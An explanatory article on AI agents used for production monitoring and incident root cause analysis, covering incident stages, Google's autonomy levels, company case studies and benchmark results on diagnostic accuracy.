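# AI agents for production monitoring and incident analysis: what must be in place before they are trusted

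## Incidents in live systems and the agents now used on them

Engineers use "production" to mean the live systems that serve real users, as opposed to the test environments where new code runs first. An incident is an event that harms or threatens a live service and needs a response. At most companies with a large online service, the response starts with an on-call engineer, who must answer alerts during a given shift. Google built a discipline around this work more than twenty years ago and called it site reliability engineering (SRE). Since 2023, researchers and companies have given parts of the work to large language models, and since about 2025 to AI agents, which gather evidence on their own and in some cases change the live system.

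### One incident from alert to review

In an invented online shop, about 100 customers a minute press "pay", and each press sends a request to a program called the checkout service. At 14:00 the team releases a new version of it. The new code opens a connection to the order database for every request and sometimes fails to close it. The database accepts only a fixed number of connections. By 14:06 none are left, and 40% of checkout requests fail.

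Nobody at the shop knows this yet. The staff have only telemetry, the data a running system emits about itself. Metrics are numbers over time, such as the share of checkout requests that fail each minute. Logs are records of events, such as the line the checkout service writes whenever it times out waiting for a connection. Traces follow one request through many services, so a trace of a failed checkout would show the request passing quickly through the shopping basket and then waiting thirty seconds in the checkout service. Telemetry has gaps and errors. Many systems keep only a sample of their traces, and clocks on different machines disagree. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of the field, *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, that retries and queues can make a service affected by a fault look worse than the service that contains it.

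The alert is based on a service-level objective, which Google's *Implementing SLOs* defines as a target level for a service's reliability. The shop's target is that 99.9% of checkout requests succeed over 30 days. At 100 requests a minute, that allows 4,320 failures out of 4.32 million requests. With 40 failing every minute, the month's allowance would last 108 minutes. An automatic rule tracks how fast the allowance shrinks, and at 14:09 it messages the on-call engineer's phone. Detection has taken three minutes, measured from when customers first felt the harm. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* starts the clock at that point, even if the monitoring missed it.

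The engineer now does triage, which means deciding how serious the incident is, which alerts belong to it and which team should handle it. Two more alerts have arrived, one about a drop in payment traffic and one about a warehouse that has stopped receiving orders. She recognises that all three alerts belong to one incident and rates it severe. Then she looks at the list of recent changes, sees the 14:00 release and restores the old version. The failures stop at 14:27, after about 840 lost checkouts.

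That rollback is a mitigation, an action that ends or reduces the harm to users whether or not anyone knows the cause. She does not know the cause. Restarting the checkout service instead would have freed the connections, and checkout would have worked for a few minutes before failing again.

Mitigation also comes before recovery. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* counts an incident as mitigated once the severe effect on the product is over, even if the system is still degraded, and as recovered once the system operates normally. The shop recovers at 14:50, when it has worked through the orders that got stuck. Mean time to mitigate (MTTM) is the average time to mitigation over many incidents, and this one contributes 21 minutes. Builders of AI tools for operations often quote MTTM, but Davidovič's *Incident Metrics in SRE* used simulations to show that averages of this sort are a poor basis for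 decisions or for judging trends. For example, nine incidents of 20 minutes and one of five hours average 48 minutes, so one long incident can hide a real improvement in the others.

Once the shop is working again, the team turns to root cause analysis, the search for the fault that set off the incident. How far back to search depends partly on how "root cause" is defined. Zhao and colleagues define it as the earliest condition in the causal chain that an operator could have acted on, and they allow for several in one incident. By that definition, the unclosed connection is a root cause, and arguably so is a load test that was too short to use up the connections. The team records both in the post-incident review, or postmortem, a written study of the incident that also includes a timeline and a list of changes to make.

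Engineers don't always follow these stages in the order the diagrams show. *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) lists detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. Zhao and colleagues split diagnosis in two and add a learning stage at the end. Both lists put diagnosis before mitigation, but the shop's engineer mitigated first because a recent release is easy to undo. An agent can therefore be very good at naming causes and still do little to shorten an outage of this kind.

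### What makes a program an agent

An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop, chooses its own next step and acts through tools. Each tool call is a request to another system to read or change something. In the shop's incident, an agent might read the alert, query the failure metric, find that the trouble began at 14:06, look up recent changes and then search the logs of the service that had just changed. Every result goes back into the model's input and shapes the next request. The loop ends when the model produces an answer, hands over to a person or reaches a limit.

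Birol Yildiz, who runs the incident-response company ilert, distinguishes agents from workflows in *Birol Yildiz on Building an Agentic AI SRE*, a May 2026 interview on the podcast SE Radio. He considers a program that checks a mailbox every hour and has a language model draft replies to be only a workflow, because its steps never vary. Zhao and colleagues count a system as agentic if it has at least two of these: an explicit operational goal, a running record of the investigation or its hypotheses, repeated choice of what to look at next, and a decision to stop, escalate or act that depends on new evidence. Their test is fairly generous, and some products that pass it would fail Yildiz's.

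A fixed script follows the same path every time. The shop could have written one that posts the latest releases and the last hundred log lines to the team's chat after each checkout alert. That would have been enough for this incident. If the cause were an expired certificate at the payment company, the script would post the same information, which would not help. Engineers can write more scripts, or more runbooks (step-by-step instructions for known problems), but they have to foresee each case. Scripts are still cheap and predictable for known cases. *AI in SRE*, a Google blog post by Malesevic and Heiser, states as a design principle that operations which conventional automation already handles well do not need an AI replacement.

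Statistical anomaly detection predates both the agents and their language models. It learns what a metric normally looks like and flags departures, but it does not find out why the metric moved. It also has trouble distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in the white paper *AI in SRE* that accompanies the post, observe that a feature launch or an ordinary shift in traffic can easily look like a failure. Malesevic and Heiser describe how Google still uses the technique for cloud products whose customers differ too much for a single alert threshold, with agents collecting the signals and a forecasting model doing the statistics. That division of labour fits the survey's findings. Language models that search logs or metrics for anomalies directly bring mixed gains at high cost, and Zhao and colleagues prefer to use specialised models for the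 constant scoring and language models to interpret the anomalies found.

### From tickets to tools

The first language models used for incident analysis were given only the ticket, the short text that opens an incident's file. Ahmed and colleagues, at Microsoft, further trained models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on past incidents, then had them suggest causes and fixes for other incidents from their titles and summaries. The data covered 44,340 incidents from 1,759 services. When 25 engineers scored suggestions for incidents they had handled themselves, the best model averaged 2.88 out of 5 for correctness on causes, and another reached 3.16 on mitigations. More than 70% of the engineers still rated the approach as a whole 3 or better. But these models could not look anything up beyond the ticket. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) introduced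 RCACopilot, which collects diagnostic data before passing it to the model, though engineers had to build the collection steps by hand for each type of incident. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (Roy, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also from Microsoft, let the model choose what to look up. The agent ran on GPT-4, long since superseded, and at first could search only the incident's own report and past ones. It identified the right cause in 35% of about 100 hand-checked cases, compared with 39% for two simpler methods, but it invented facts in only 4% of them, compared with 12% and 40% for the simpler methods. The researchers then connected it to the databases and troubleshooting guides of one Azure team. It consistently recognised one kind of false alarm, and on harder incidents it completed one or two diagnostic steps before reaching its limit of 20 rounds.

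Products and in-house systems followed in 2025 and 2026. When ilert began in late 2024, it planned to have a model look at screenshots of dashboards in a browser. Yildiz credits the change of plan to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and to the Model Context Protocol, a standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting agents to outside systems. *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, cites Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent and a product from Resolve AI. Google has also built agents, one of which already handles minor incidents without prior approval. Researchers developed test environments during the same period. Chen, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *AIOpsLab*, built one that injects faults into a small cloud system, and Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, complain that benchmarks of what they call agentic site reliability engineering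 typically use toy software. Evidence from real use is thin. *Causely* (2026), a study by a vendor with an interest in favourable results, acknowledges that deployments are at an early stage and that nobody has rigorously measured how effective they are. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems that use language models and found 14 that only advise, six that investigate without being able to change anything, and two that can make changes. Neither of those two is supported by a controlled comparison from production.

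### Who does what: Google's levels of autonomy

The term "AI agent for incidents" can mean a program that writes a paragraph for an engineer or one that reroutes a country's traffic. Papapanagiotou and colleagues sort these agents into five levels by which parts of the work people still do.

| Level | Monitors | Investigates | Approves the action | Acts | Resolves incidents that need several steps and no set playbook |
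|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | people | people | people | people | people |
| L1, assisted | agent | agent | people | people | people |
| L2, partial autonomy | agent | agent | people | agent | people |
| L3, high autonomy | agent | agent | agent, for specific well-defined cases | agent, for the same cases | people |
| L4, full autonomy | agent | agent | agent | agent | agent |

The white paper's table and the prose beneath it differ slightly. The table heads the third column "Mitigate" and the fifth "Self Direct", where the prose has approval and multi-step resolution. The version above follows the prose because "Mitigate" is hard to tell apart from the next heading, "Actuate". At L0, the table marks monitoring as automated, while in the prose people do everything. The version above follows the prose here too, although even a team with no AI usually has automatic alarms.

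In the shop's incident, an L1 agent would point to the 14:00 release and leave the rollback to the engineer. An L2 agent would prepare the rollback and wait for her approval. An L3 agent would roll back at once if the team had put "undo a release less than an hour old" on the list of actions it may take alone. If the failures continued after the rollback, an L4 agent would work out another fix to try. One agent can work at different levels for different jobs, as Google's does.

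Zhao and colleagues, like Google, use a scale from L0 to L4, but the levels have different meanings. An agent that investigates and changes nothing is L2 on their scale and L1 on Google's, so readers comparing sources need to know which scale a level comes from.

### Why trust needs conditions here

A wrong answer does most damage when someone believes it in a hurry. Suppose that at 14:12 the shop's agent wrongly reports an outage at the payment company, which seems plausible because payment traffic has collapsed. The engineer spends twenty minutes on the phone to the payment company while another 800 checkouts fail. One of the engineers whom Ahmed and colleagues interviewed worried that an incorrect suggestion would make the investigation longer. Roy and colleagues found a subtler problem, in which the model named the right cause but added invented details, such as a restart that had never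 happened. About a quarter of the correct answers from their simplest method contained errors like that. Even a correct diagnosis saves less time than it seems to if the system skipped the diagnostic steps, because the engineer must then carry them out to confirm it.

A wrong action can cause another outage. Even the shop's rollback, which looks harmless, could have turned a partial failure into a total one. If the 14:00 release had also changed how the database stores orders, the old version might have been unable to read the new ones. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that undoing a release can remove security patches that others have shipped since. They also warn that draining a cell, which means taking one group of machines out of service so that traffic goes elsewhere, is low-risk on an ordinary day but high-risk during a regional peak. They expect an agent's mistake to reach further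 and spread faster than a person's, because agents work quickly and at scale.

People make such mistakes too. Zhao and colleagues cite older studies in which operators' own actions were a prominent source of outages, so it would be wrong to judge agents against a flawless engineer. But coworkers can ask an engineer what she did and why, and can tell her to stop, whereas someone has to build ways to question and stop an agent.

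They correspond to the three central conditions for trusting an agent with this work. Action logging means keeping a record, outside the agent's control, of what it read, asked for and changed. Transparency means that people can see and check which evidence a conclusion rests on and which alternatives the agent rejected. The agent's explanation of itself is model output and can be wrong, so it cannot replace the log. Rapid halting means that a person or an automatic limit can stop the agent before the damage spreads.

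Limited access and testing support these three. An agent without permission to alter the order database cannot corrupt it, even if its diagnosis is wrong. Testing shows how often the diagnosis is wrong, which is hard to learn from live use. ilert can time every investigation its agent completes, but Yildiz says it cannot measure accuracy nearly as well, because that depends on customers pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which they usually don't do.

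## How an agent watches a system and investigates an incident

Nearly everything an agent does during an incident is reading, and only some agents also change the system. Amazon, Google, Meta and Anthropic have each published accounts of agents that work this way on their own systems, and the investigations follow much the same steps.

### From the alert to the brief

An alert contains little information. The one that reached the shop's engineer at 14:09 would give the name of the checkout service, the target it was missing and the time. Before an agent can explain the failure, it has to collect context: when the trouble began, which services and regions it affects, what else is alerting, and what anyone changed shortly before. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), people spend much of an incident turning the ticket's wording into queries, the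 results into hypotheses and the hypotheses into fixes. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk about his work as a reliability engineer at Anthropic, Palcuie recommends giving the agent both the alert's text and the query behind it. The agent can then rerun that query by region, cloud provider or error code and compare the result with last week's.

Next the agent proposes explanations for the failed checkouts. At least three are plausible: the 14:00 release is holding on to database connections, the payment company is down, or a surge of customers has overwhelmed the database. Any of the three would make checkouts fail, so counting the failures again would not help the agent choose between them. It needs queries whose results depend on which explanation is right.

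| Explanation | Requests per minute | Where a failed request spends its time |
|---|---|---|
| The new release keeps connections open | about 100, as usual | waiting for a database connection |
| The payment company is down | about 100, as usual | waiting for the payment company |
| A surge of customers | far above 100 | waiting for a database connection |

The first query returns 100 requests a minute, which rules out the surge. The second shows failed requests waiting for the database, which rules out the payment company. Only the release remains, and the agent can look for direct evidence that it caused the failures, such as a count of open connections that climbs from 14:00.

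The same symptoms in a real incident can have several possible causes. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring type of incident at Meta in which the servers that run AI models start rejecting requests and their processes keep terminating. The cause might be a failure in another service, test traffic, a software or configuration change, or requests in a form the servers can't handle. Each cause needs different evidence and a different fix. Meta's engineers reuse the tests that distinguished these causes last time, but they don't assume that the cause is the same. The paper's agent, also called Diviner, follows the same rule.

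Agents can misread an empty result. If a search of the checkout logs finds no connection timeouts, that is evidence against the release as the cause only if the search covered the right service and the right minutes, had permission to read the logs, and finished. A search that timed out is no evidence either way. Ghosh and colleagues warn that general-purpose agents can treat a failed query as proof that a symptom is absent, so Diviner records the target, time range and status of every query.

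An agent should also be careful about blaming recent changes. A release shortly before a failure is a plausible cause, but large companies release software all day, so almost any outage will come soon after some change. If undoing the change doesn't help, it is less likely to be the cause, although it may still be one of two causes.

A failed fix can help locate the fault. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a simulated outage in which an engineer works with Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in a terminal. The agent fetches the incident's details, looks for metrics that moved together, checks the logs for unusual patterns and recommends restarting the failing program. The engineer agrees, but the restart fails. The agent then finds that every other program on the same group of machines is healthy, so the fault is probably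 in this program's own code or settings. The engineer points it to the source code, and in under two minutes it finds a logic error in a recent configuration change. The example illustrates the process well, but it is a demonstration by the company that makes the agent and doesn't show how often the process succeeds.

The agent must also be able to end the loop without an answer. According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, an agent that can't stop when evidence is thin uses up its budget on noisy queries and eventually settles on an unreliable clue. Ghosh and colleagues want an unresolved investigation to give the engineer at least a direction or a useful next test to run.

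A good brief for the shop would take only a few lines: "Checkout has been failing 40% of its requests since 14:06. The 14:00 release is the likely cause, because open connections have climbed since it went out. Traffic is normal and the payment company is responding. I recommend restoring the old version once someone has confirmed that it can read orders written by the new one." Each claim should link to its query so that the engineer can check it without repeating the whole investigation.

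### Thirteen minutes at Amazon

The engineers who run the servers for Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, have an agent that investigates their alarms before they do. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning because responses from one of the AI models behind Kiro were stalling partway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a dispatcher, a program that watches the ticket queue, started an agent session for it. The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm.

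The team's agent is the same command-line version of Kiro that customers use, with no specially trained model. The engineers added a file of operating rules, a library of playbooks, and connections to logs, tickets, release pipelines and the team's chat. The agent has read-only credentials for the team's Amazon cloud accounts.

Somarouthu divides the investigation into five stages: orient, measure, classify, rule out and publish. The finished ticket described the stalls and the harm to customers, set out the evidence and recommended a next action. Somarouthu calls the diagnosis defensible and writes that the agent had ruled out every competing hypothesis, but the ticket still named two possible causes, a bug in production or a problem with scaling capacity. These call for different responses, and Somarouthu gives the engineer's one-sentence reply as either "file the escalation" or "address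 the production bug". The agent had done most of the labour by gathering the evidence and narrowing the possible causes, but a person still had to decide between the remaining two.

An alarm from the week before is a better example of a query that separates explanations. A newly added model seemed to have run out of capacity everywhere, which should have caused errors in all of the team's cells, the isolated groups of machines that serve requests. The agent used each error's request ID to look up which cell had handled it, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two cells. (The post also reports zero errors in the remaining cells, which leaves 3.5% unaccounted for. Perhaps some errors had no routing record.) This ruled out a general shortage. The agent then suspected that the cells had unequal quotas, checked with its read-only credentials, and found a bug in a system that Kiro depends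 on. Somarouthu points out that an engineer could have done all this, but probably not during an incident on a weekend night, across dozens of accounts.

The strongest available model leads the investigation, while cheaper, faster models run the many small searches. When a judgment is ambiguous, the system queries models from three different providers at once and gathers more evidence if they disagree. This seems sensible, but agreement is less informative, since a misleading graph can lead all three models to the same wrong answer.

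Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls. The other 3.1% presumably include posting the diagnosis to the ticket. Somarouthu treats reads as safe, and they can't corrupt a database, but they can have side effects. Ghosh and colleagues warn that agents can overload monitoring systems designed for people, who type one query at a time. Parallel agents can also flood other teams with duplicate tickets. Kiro's agents use a shared record to prevent this, so if ten of them notice the same incident, they file only one ticket with the team responsible.

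The time of 13 minutes and 35 seconds comes from a single incident that the team chose to publish. Somarouthu's only comparison is that no human would have started investigating at that hour. That may be true of this rotation, but it doesn't show how long an engineer would have needed.

### Why long investigations run out of room

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and each result in an investigation uses up some of it. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. A log search that returns 500 lines of 40 tokens each uses 20,000 tokens, so ten such searches fill the window. By then the agent may have looked at only two or three services. It must either stop or discard earlier evidence, perhaps including the result that ruled out the payment company an hour earlier. According to Somarouthu, long investigations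 fail from running out of context before they fail for any other reason.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), from IBM Research, reports that the order in which an agent retrieves, summarises and presents evidence changes its conclusions. An agent that reads the payment alerts first may therefore reach a different answer from one that starts with the list of releases, even when both have the same facts.

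Instructions also take up room. Kiro's team has 107 playbooks, each covering one situation, and Somarouthu found that putting them all in the model's standing instructions stops working at about ten playbooks. The agent therefore keeps only an index of the playbooks loaded, and opens one in full when a ticket matches its entry. Facts that every investigation needs also stay loaded, and the agent can search an archive of hundreds of past investigations.

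This arrangement lets engineers write playbooks as long as the problem requires. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes the agent on the company's continuous integration team, which runs the automatic tests that code must pass before release. One of the agent's playbooks has 617 lines and covers a single class of bug. Sachin Malhotra, an engineer on the team, worked through an incident with Claude step by step and then had Claude write the playbook from that experience. At a guess of 15 tokens a line, it takes up about 9,000 tokens, so it is worth loading only for incidents that involve that class of bug.

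Sub-agents save room in a different way. The lead agent gives a narrow question to a second agent, which starts with its own empty context. For the shop, the question might be whether the payment company returned any errors between 14:00 and 14:15. The sub-agent reads thousands of log lines and returns one sentence, so the lead's context grows by only that sentence. Several sub-agents can also work at once. Anthropic's agent sends one to each system it depends on for evidence, and Diviner has a lead and a set of workers that don't share a context.

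The lead agent doesn't see what the sub-agent leaves out, though. If the sub-agent returns "no payment errors" because its search timed out, the lead has a false result and no log lines that would reveal the mistake. This is a good reason to require sub-agents to return the query and its status along with the answer. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* describes a stricter design where the model looks at one part of the system at a time, with a fixed limit on context, and an ordinary program controls the order.

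### Google's chain of tools

Google divides the work among several tools. The first, Detectr, starts with user complaints rather than telemetry. Engineers write alerts mostly for failures they have seen or imagined, so a new kind of failure can harm users while every metric looks normal. Detectr collects posts from social media, support tickets and product forums. It discards the irrelevant ones, groups the rest into possible outages, removes groups that look like noise, and writes a report on each remaining group. Papapanagiotou and colleagues reason that complaining takes effort, so people who do it have usually met a real problem. Teams at Google Cloud, Ads, YouTube and Search use the tool. According to the white paper, it has spared customers hundreds of cumulative hours of disruption, but the paper does not describe how Google measured this.

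When an alert fires, AI Alert intercepts it before it reaches a person. It has about two minutes to query monitoring systems, logs, recent changes and the map of service dependencies, all in parallel. It then attaches its findings to the alert, with links to the source data. AI Alert can't change anything in production. Its time is limited because failures continue while the alert is held. If the shop's alert waited two minutes before reaching the engineer, another 80 checkouts would fail. The added context has to save her more than two minutes of searching to make up for the delay.

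Incident Hypothesis takes over once someone declares an incident. It uses much of the same data, along with playbooks and similar past incidents, to give the engineer a single credible lead and steps to verify it. A single lead is quicker to read than several, but the verification steps are important because an engineer under pressure may not look much further.

The Investigation Dashboards system builds a dashboard of evidence for each incident, so engineers don't have to search through fixed dashboards that are mostly unrelated to it. It uses more than a hundred "troubleshooters", which are automatic checks that product teams wrote for their own services. The system first flags metrics that look abnormal, then matches changes to the alert, then judges which are worth investigating. The most ambitious step is deciding whether a suspicious change caused the incident. Google reports that replacing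 manual data gathering with automatic anomaly detection raised the number of findings by 195%, but the white paper doesn't give the share that were relevant, so it's unclear how much the increase helped.

AI Operator handles incidents from alert to mitigation. It pursues several lines of investigation in parallel, guided by examples of how experts handled similar incidents, and can start sub-agents for deeper analysis. It is designed to use as few tokens as possible in each step to help keep the model from losing track or inventing things during a long investigation. The engineer can read its reasoning text as it works and comment on any step.

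After settling on a cause, AI Operator chooses a mitigation. It needs an engineer's approval for critical operations (L2 on Google's scale) and acts alone on minor incidents (L3). In both cases, a separate safety system checks the action before it is carried out. AI Operator then waits for a set period. If the alert clears, it stops. Otherwise, it investigates again and proposes something else. The length of the wait matters because failures can return after a brief recovery. If an agent had restarted the shop's checkout service and waited only a minute or two, it would have closed the incident just before the failures returned.

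If AI Operator can't find the cause, or the incident falls outside its limits, it hands over to an engineer and posts its full investigation history. Google has run it on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how many it resolved.

### What Claude found in Anthropic's own outages

Anthropic's engineers use Claude, the company's model, to investigate its own failures. On New Year's Eve, with few staff at work, requests to Claude Opus 4.5 began failing with internal server errors. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate the errors. He had already written a file explaining how a request travels through the company's systems, and another shared file explained where to find the main data tables.

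Within seconds Claude had traced the errors to a crash in the code that processes images. The code had been live for weeks without trouble, so Claude pulled up some of the failing requests and found that each contained exactly 22 images. It then looked up who had sent them. About 200 accounts had started sending such requests at roughly the same time that night. They belonged to a group of about 4,000 accounts with the same email pattern, and the other 3,800 had never sent a request, so Claude concluded that this was fraud.

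Palcuie admits he would have filed a bug for the programming team and gone no further. The crash was a real bug, and fixing it would have stopped the errors but left thousands of fraudulent accounts in place. Claude found the accounts because it kept looking for what the failing requests had in common, long after it had an adequate explanation for the errors. It also relied on a small detail, the number 22, which a sub-agent that reported only "crashes in image processing" would have left out.

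In a second incident, Rust programs were crashing in production. Palcuie started reading the logs, while a colleague who had been on the team for two or three months and had no on-call training pointed Claude at the same logs. Claude identified the file, the line and the failed check before Palcuie had finished two pages. It then counted the crashes minute by minute and found them on two independent hardware platforms, which made a fault at one supplier unlikely.

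The continuous integration team reports similar speed on smaller problems. At ten one evening, an engineer learned that about 44 tests for a new service weren't running. Claude found that they had disappeared that morning when someone turned on a feature flag (a switch that turns code on or off without a new release). It advised that the flag was safe to turn off again. A colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate had returned to normal. The engineer estimates that such an investigation used to take him about an hour. Across incidents, the agent posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after the incident opens, and in the fastest cases it names the cause within four minutes.

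These are selected successes, and Anthropic published the second set in an article that promotes its product. Asked whether Claude fixes Anthropic's incidents, Palcuie answers no. He considers it superhuman at gathering evidence, but in one recurring type of outage it attributes the fault to a rise in traffic that is really a consequence of it. Claude may do worse there because two curves that rise together don't show which caused the other, whereas in each of the successes an error message, a line number or a flag that someone had switched that morning pointed quite directly to the cause.

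### How much time the agents save

The published times are similar. Kiro's agent took 13 minutes and 35 seconds in its showcase, Anthropic's posts a first analysis after a median of 14 minutes, and Diviner produces a first useful hypothesis after a median of 7 minutes and a conclusion after about 15. The shop's engineer received her alert at 14:09 and had stopped the failures by 14:27. An analysis that took 14 minutes would have reached her at 14:23, probably after she had found the release herself. Agents at this speed are more useful when the cause is hard to find or the engineer is asleep.

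According to Google's own figures, Incident Hypothesis cut mean time to mitigate by 10%, and Investigation Dashboards cut it by roughly 44% "for supported incidents".

The smaller figure comes from an A/B test, which compares incidents that receive the tool's help with incidents from the same period that don't. This guards against crediting the tool with improvements that would have happened anyway. The white paper describes no comparison for the 44%. The phrase "supported incidents" suggests that the 44% covers only incidents for which the dashboards have suitable checks. Teams tend to write checks for problems they understand, so the saving may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

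Both figures are based on an average that Google's own Davidovič found unreliable for this purpose. A common rule of thumb is that an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 16 × (σ/δ)² incidents in each group, where σ is the standard deviation of the mitigation times and δ is the difference in their means. If the standard deviation equals the mean, detecting a 10% cut in the mean requires 16 × (1/0.1)², or about 1,600 incidents per group, while detecting a 44% cut requires only about 83. If the standard deviation is twice the mean, detecting the 10% cut requires about 6,400 per group.

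Google may well have enough incidents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say the company can run such tests because of its scale, but they give neither the number of incidents nor a margin of error. Few other companies could repeat the test for a 10% effect. *Measuring Incident Duration*, an independent analysis that uses simulations to calculate the necessary sample sizes, still treats it as a mistake to stop measuring incidents altogether.

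Meta's figure is larger. With Diviner's help, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% lower, and the effort before mitigation about 15% lower. Ghosh and colleagues call this an association because incidents were not randomly assigned to be handled with or without Diviner. Median mitigation times at Meta vary more than tenfold by type of cause, so even a modest difference in the mix of incidents between the two groups could produce much of the gap.

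Krafton, the South Korean company behind the game PUBG: Battlegrounds, reports a bigger improvement than any of these. Its average repair time fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, a cut of 81%, and its average detection time fell from 8.8 minutes to 1.6, as TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reported in June 2026. The company had 107 incidents in 2024 and 24 in 2026 up to that point. Krafton uses AI assistants to search for causes and draft reviews, but its engineer Junghun Kim credits the response platform the company built, "not some sort of AI magic". Over nine years Krafton had replaced five monitoring tools with one, reorganised how its teams handle incidents, and recorded who owns which code and how severe each kind of incident is. If it had also bought an agent during that period, a comparison of averages before and after would have made the agent appear responsible for the 81% cut in repair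 time.

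## Testing whether the agent finds the right cause

A diagnosis that arrives within 14 minutes is useful only if it is right. In live use, teams often can't tell whether it was, partly because some fix an outage without determining its cause. Researchers therefore test agents on incidents whose cause they already know.

### How the tests work

Most of these incidents come from demonstration systems. Testers break something on purpose, such as the network connection between two services, and save the telemetry from before and during the failure. The agent searches this saved copy, called a snapshot, and names a cause. The testers then compare its answer with the fault they introduced.

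Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA*, a benchmark launched in May 2026, has 59 such incidents. They occur on Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines. Forty are public, and 19 are secret so that no model can have trained on them. Each snapshot contains alerts, logs, metrics, traces and a map of how the services connect. The agent explores it with typed commands and submits a list of the components it considers responsible. In one public incident, requests fail at a website's front end because a network rule blocks all of its ports. Every model works inside the same simple program, gets up to 100 turns, and attempts each incident three times.

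An answer that misses any true cause scores 0. An answer that includes them all scores its precision, which is the number of true causes named divided by the number of components named. Applied to the shop, the rule works like this:

| True cause | Agent's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| the release | the release | 1 |
| the release | the release, the payment company | 1/2 |
| the release | the release, the payment company, the warehouse | 1/3 |
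| the release | the payment company | 0 |
| the release and a full disk | the release | 0 |
| the release and a full disk | the release, the full disk, the payment company | 2/3 |

Claude Opus 4.7 came first at the launch with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. Opus's 47% is its average score over 177 attempts, not the share of incidents it solved. Suppose every incident had a single cause. An agent could score 47% by naming exactly the right component in 47% of attempts and missing it in the rest. It could also score 47% by being exactly right in 30% of attempts and naming the right component plus one wrong one, which halves the score, in another 34% (30 + 34/2 = 47). It would then have found the cause in 64% of attempts. We can conclude from the average only that at most 47% of attempts were exactly right and at least 47% included every cause.

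The rule also discourages hedging. If an agent puts the probability that the release is the cause at 50% and the payment company at 40%, naming only the release scores 0.5 on average, while naming both scores (0.5 + 0.4)/2, or 0.45, even though an engineer might well prefer to hear about both. The Kiro ticket that left two possible causes open would have scored 1/2 at best. An agent that reports it can't find the cause scores 0, the same as one that confidently names the wrong company.

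Stronger models have appeared since the launch. By late November 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol led the live leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, with 56.2%, ahead of Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. Small gaps are weak evidence that one model is better, because the standard error of an average over 59 incidents can be as large as 0.5/√59, or 6.5 percentage points.

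Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable. OpenRCA, an older and widely used benchmark, has 335 incidents from a bank, a telecom system and an online market. Each task requires the agent to identify one or more of three facts: which component failed, when, and why. According to *EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), an answer counts only if every requested fact is right. Other benchmarks require only the name of the faulty service. An agent that correctly blamed an online shop's checkout service but gave the wrong reason could pass one of those benchmarks and fail on OpenRCA.

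### Why longer investigations don't score better

On ITBench-AA, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per incident, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 and scored only 30%. The scoring rule partly explains the low score, because each wrong component that a long search adds lowers it. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigated too much tended to add side effects of the fault or the tool that had injected it. Naming the tool counts as a mistake, although it is a fair answer to what broke the system.

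A long search can also be a sign that the agent won't find the right cause. Lu, Fang and colleagues (*Beyond Fault Localization*, 2026) recorded 5,000 investigations and found that agents working step by step took up to 11 more rounds on the incidents they got wrong than on those they got right. This doesn't prove that searching longer does harm, because hard incidents take longer anyway.

A more direct test is to change only the effort. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told the same models to reason harder about the same incidents. The models examined more components and took 1.5 to 4 times as long, but gained only 2 to 4 percentage points. Replacing GPT-6 Luna with the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol added 14 to 18 points with fewer queries. Using few turns doesn't guarantee a high rank either. GPT-6 Astra uses the fewest on the ITBench-AA leaderboard, 12.9 per incident,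 but is not among the top three.

### How investigations go wrong

Three studies looked beyond the final answers to find out where agents went astray.

Kim, Park and colleagues, in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, ran all 335 OpenRCA incidents with five models from 2025, which makes 1,675 runs. They used the benchmark's own agent, in which a controller does the reasoning and an executor writes code to analyse the data. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 12.5% of incidents fully right, and Claude Sonnet 4 got 3.9%. Claude Code sorted the failures into 12 pitfalls, and the researchers checked its classifications. Seven pitfalls concern the agent's own reasoning and analysis:

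| Pitfall | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Misinterprets the data it retrieved | 71% |
| Skips a relevant component or metric | 64% |
| Takes a symptom for the cause | 40% |
| Writes analysis code that fails | 27% |
| Relies on one kind of telemetry | 27% |
| Looks at the wrong time window | 23% |
| Doesn't check a finding against another source | 19% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one run can contain several pitfalls. Three of the other five pitfalls arise between the controller and the executor, for example when the executor analyses something other than what the controller specified. The last two are running out of memory and running out of steps.

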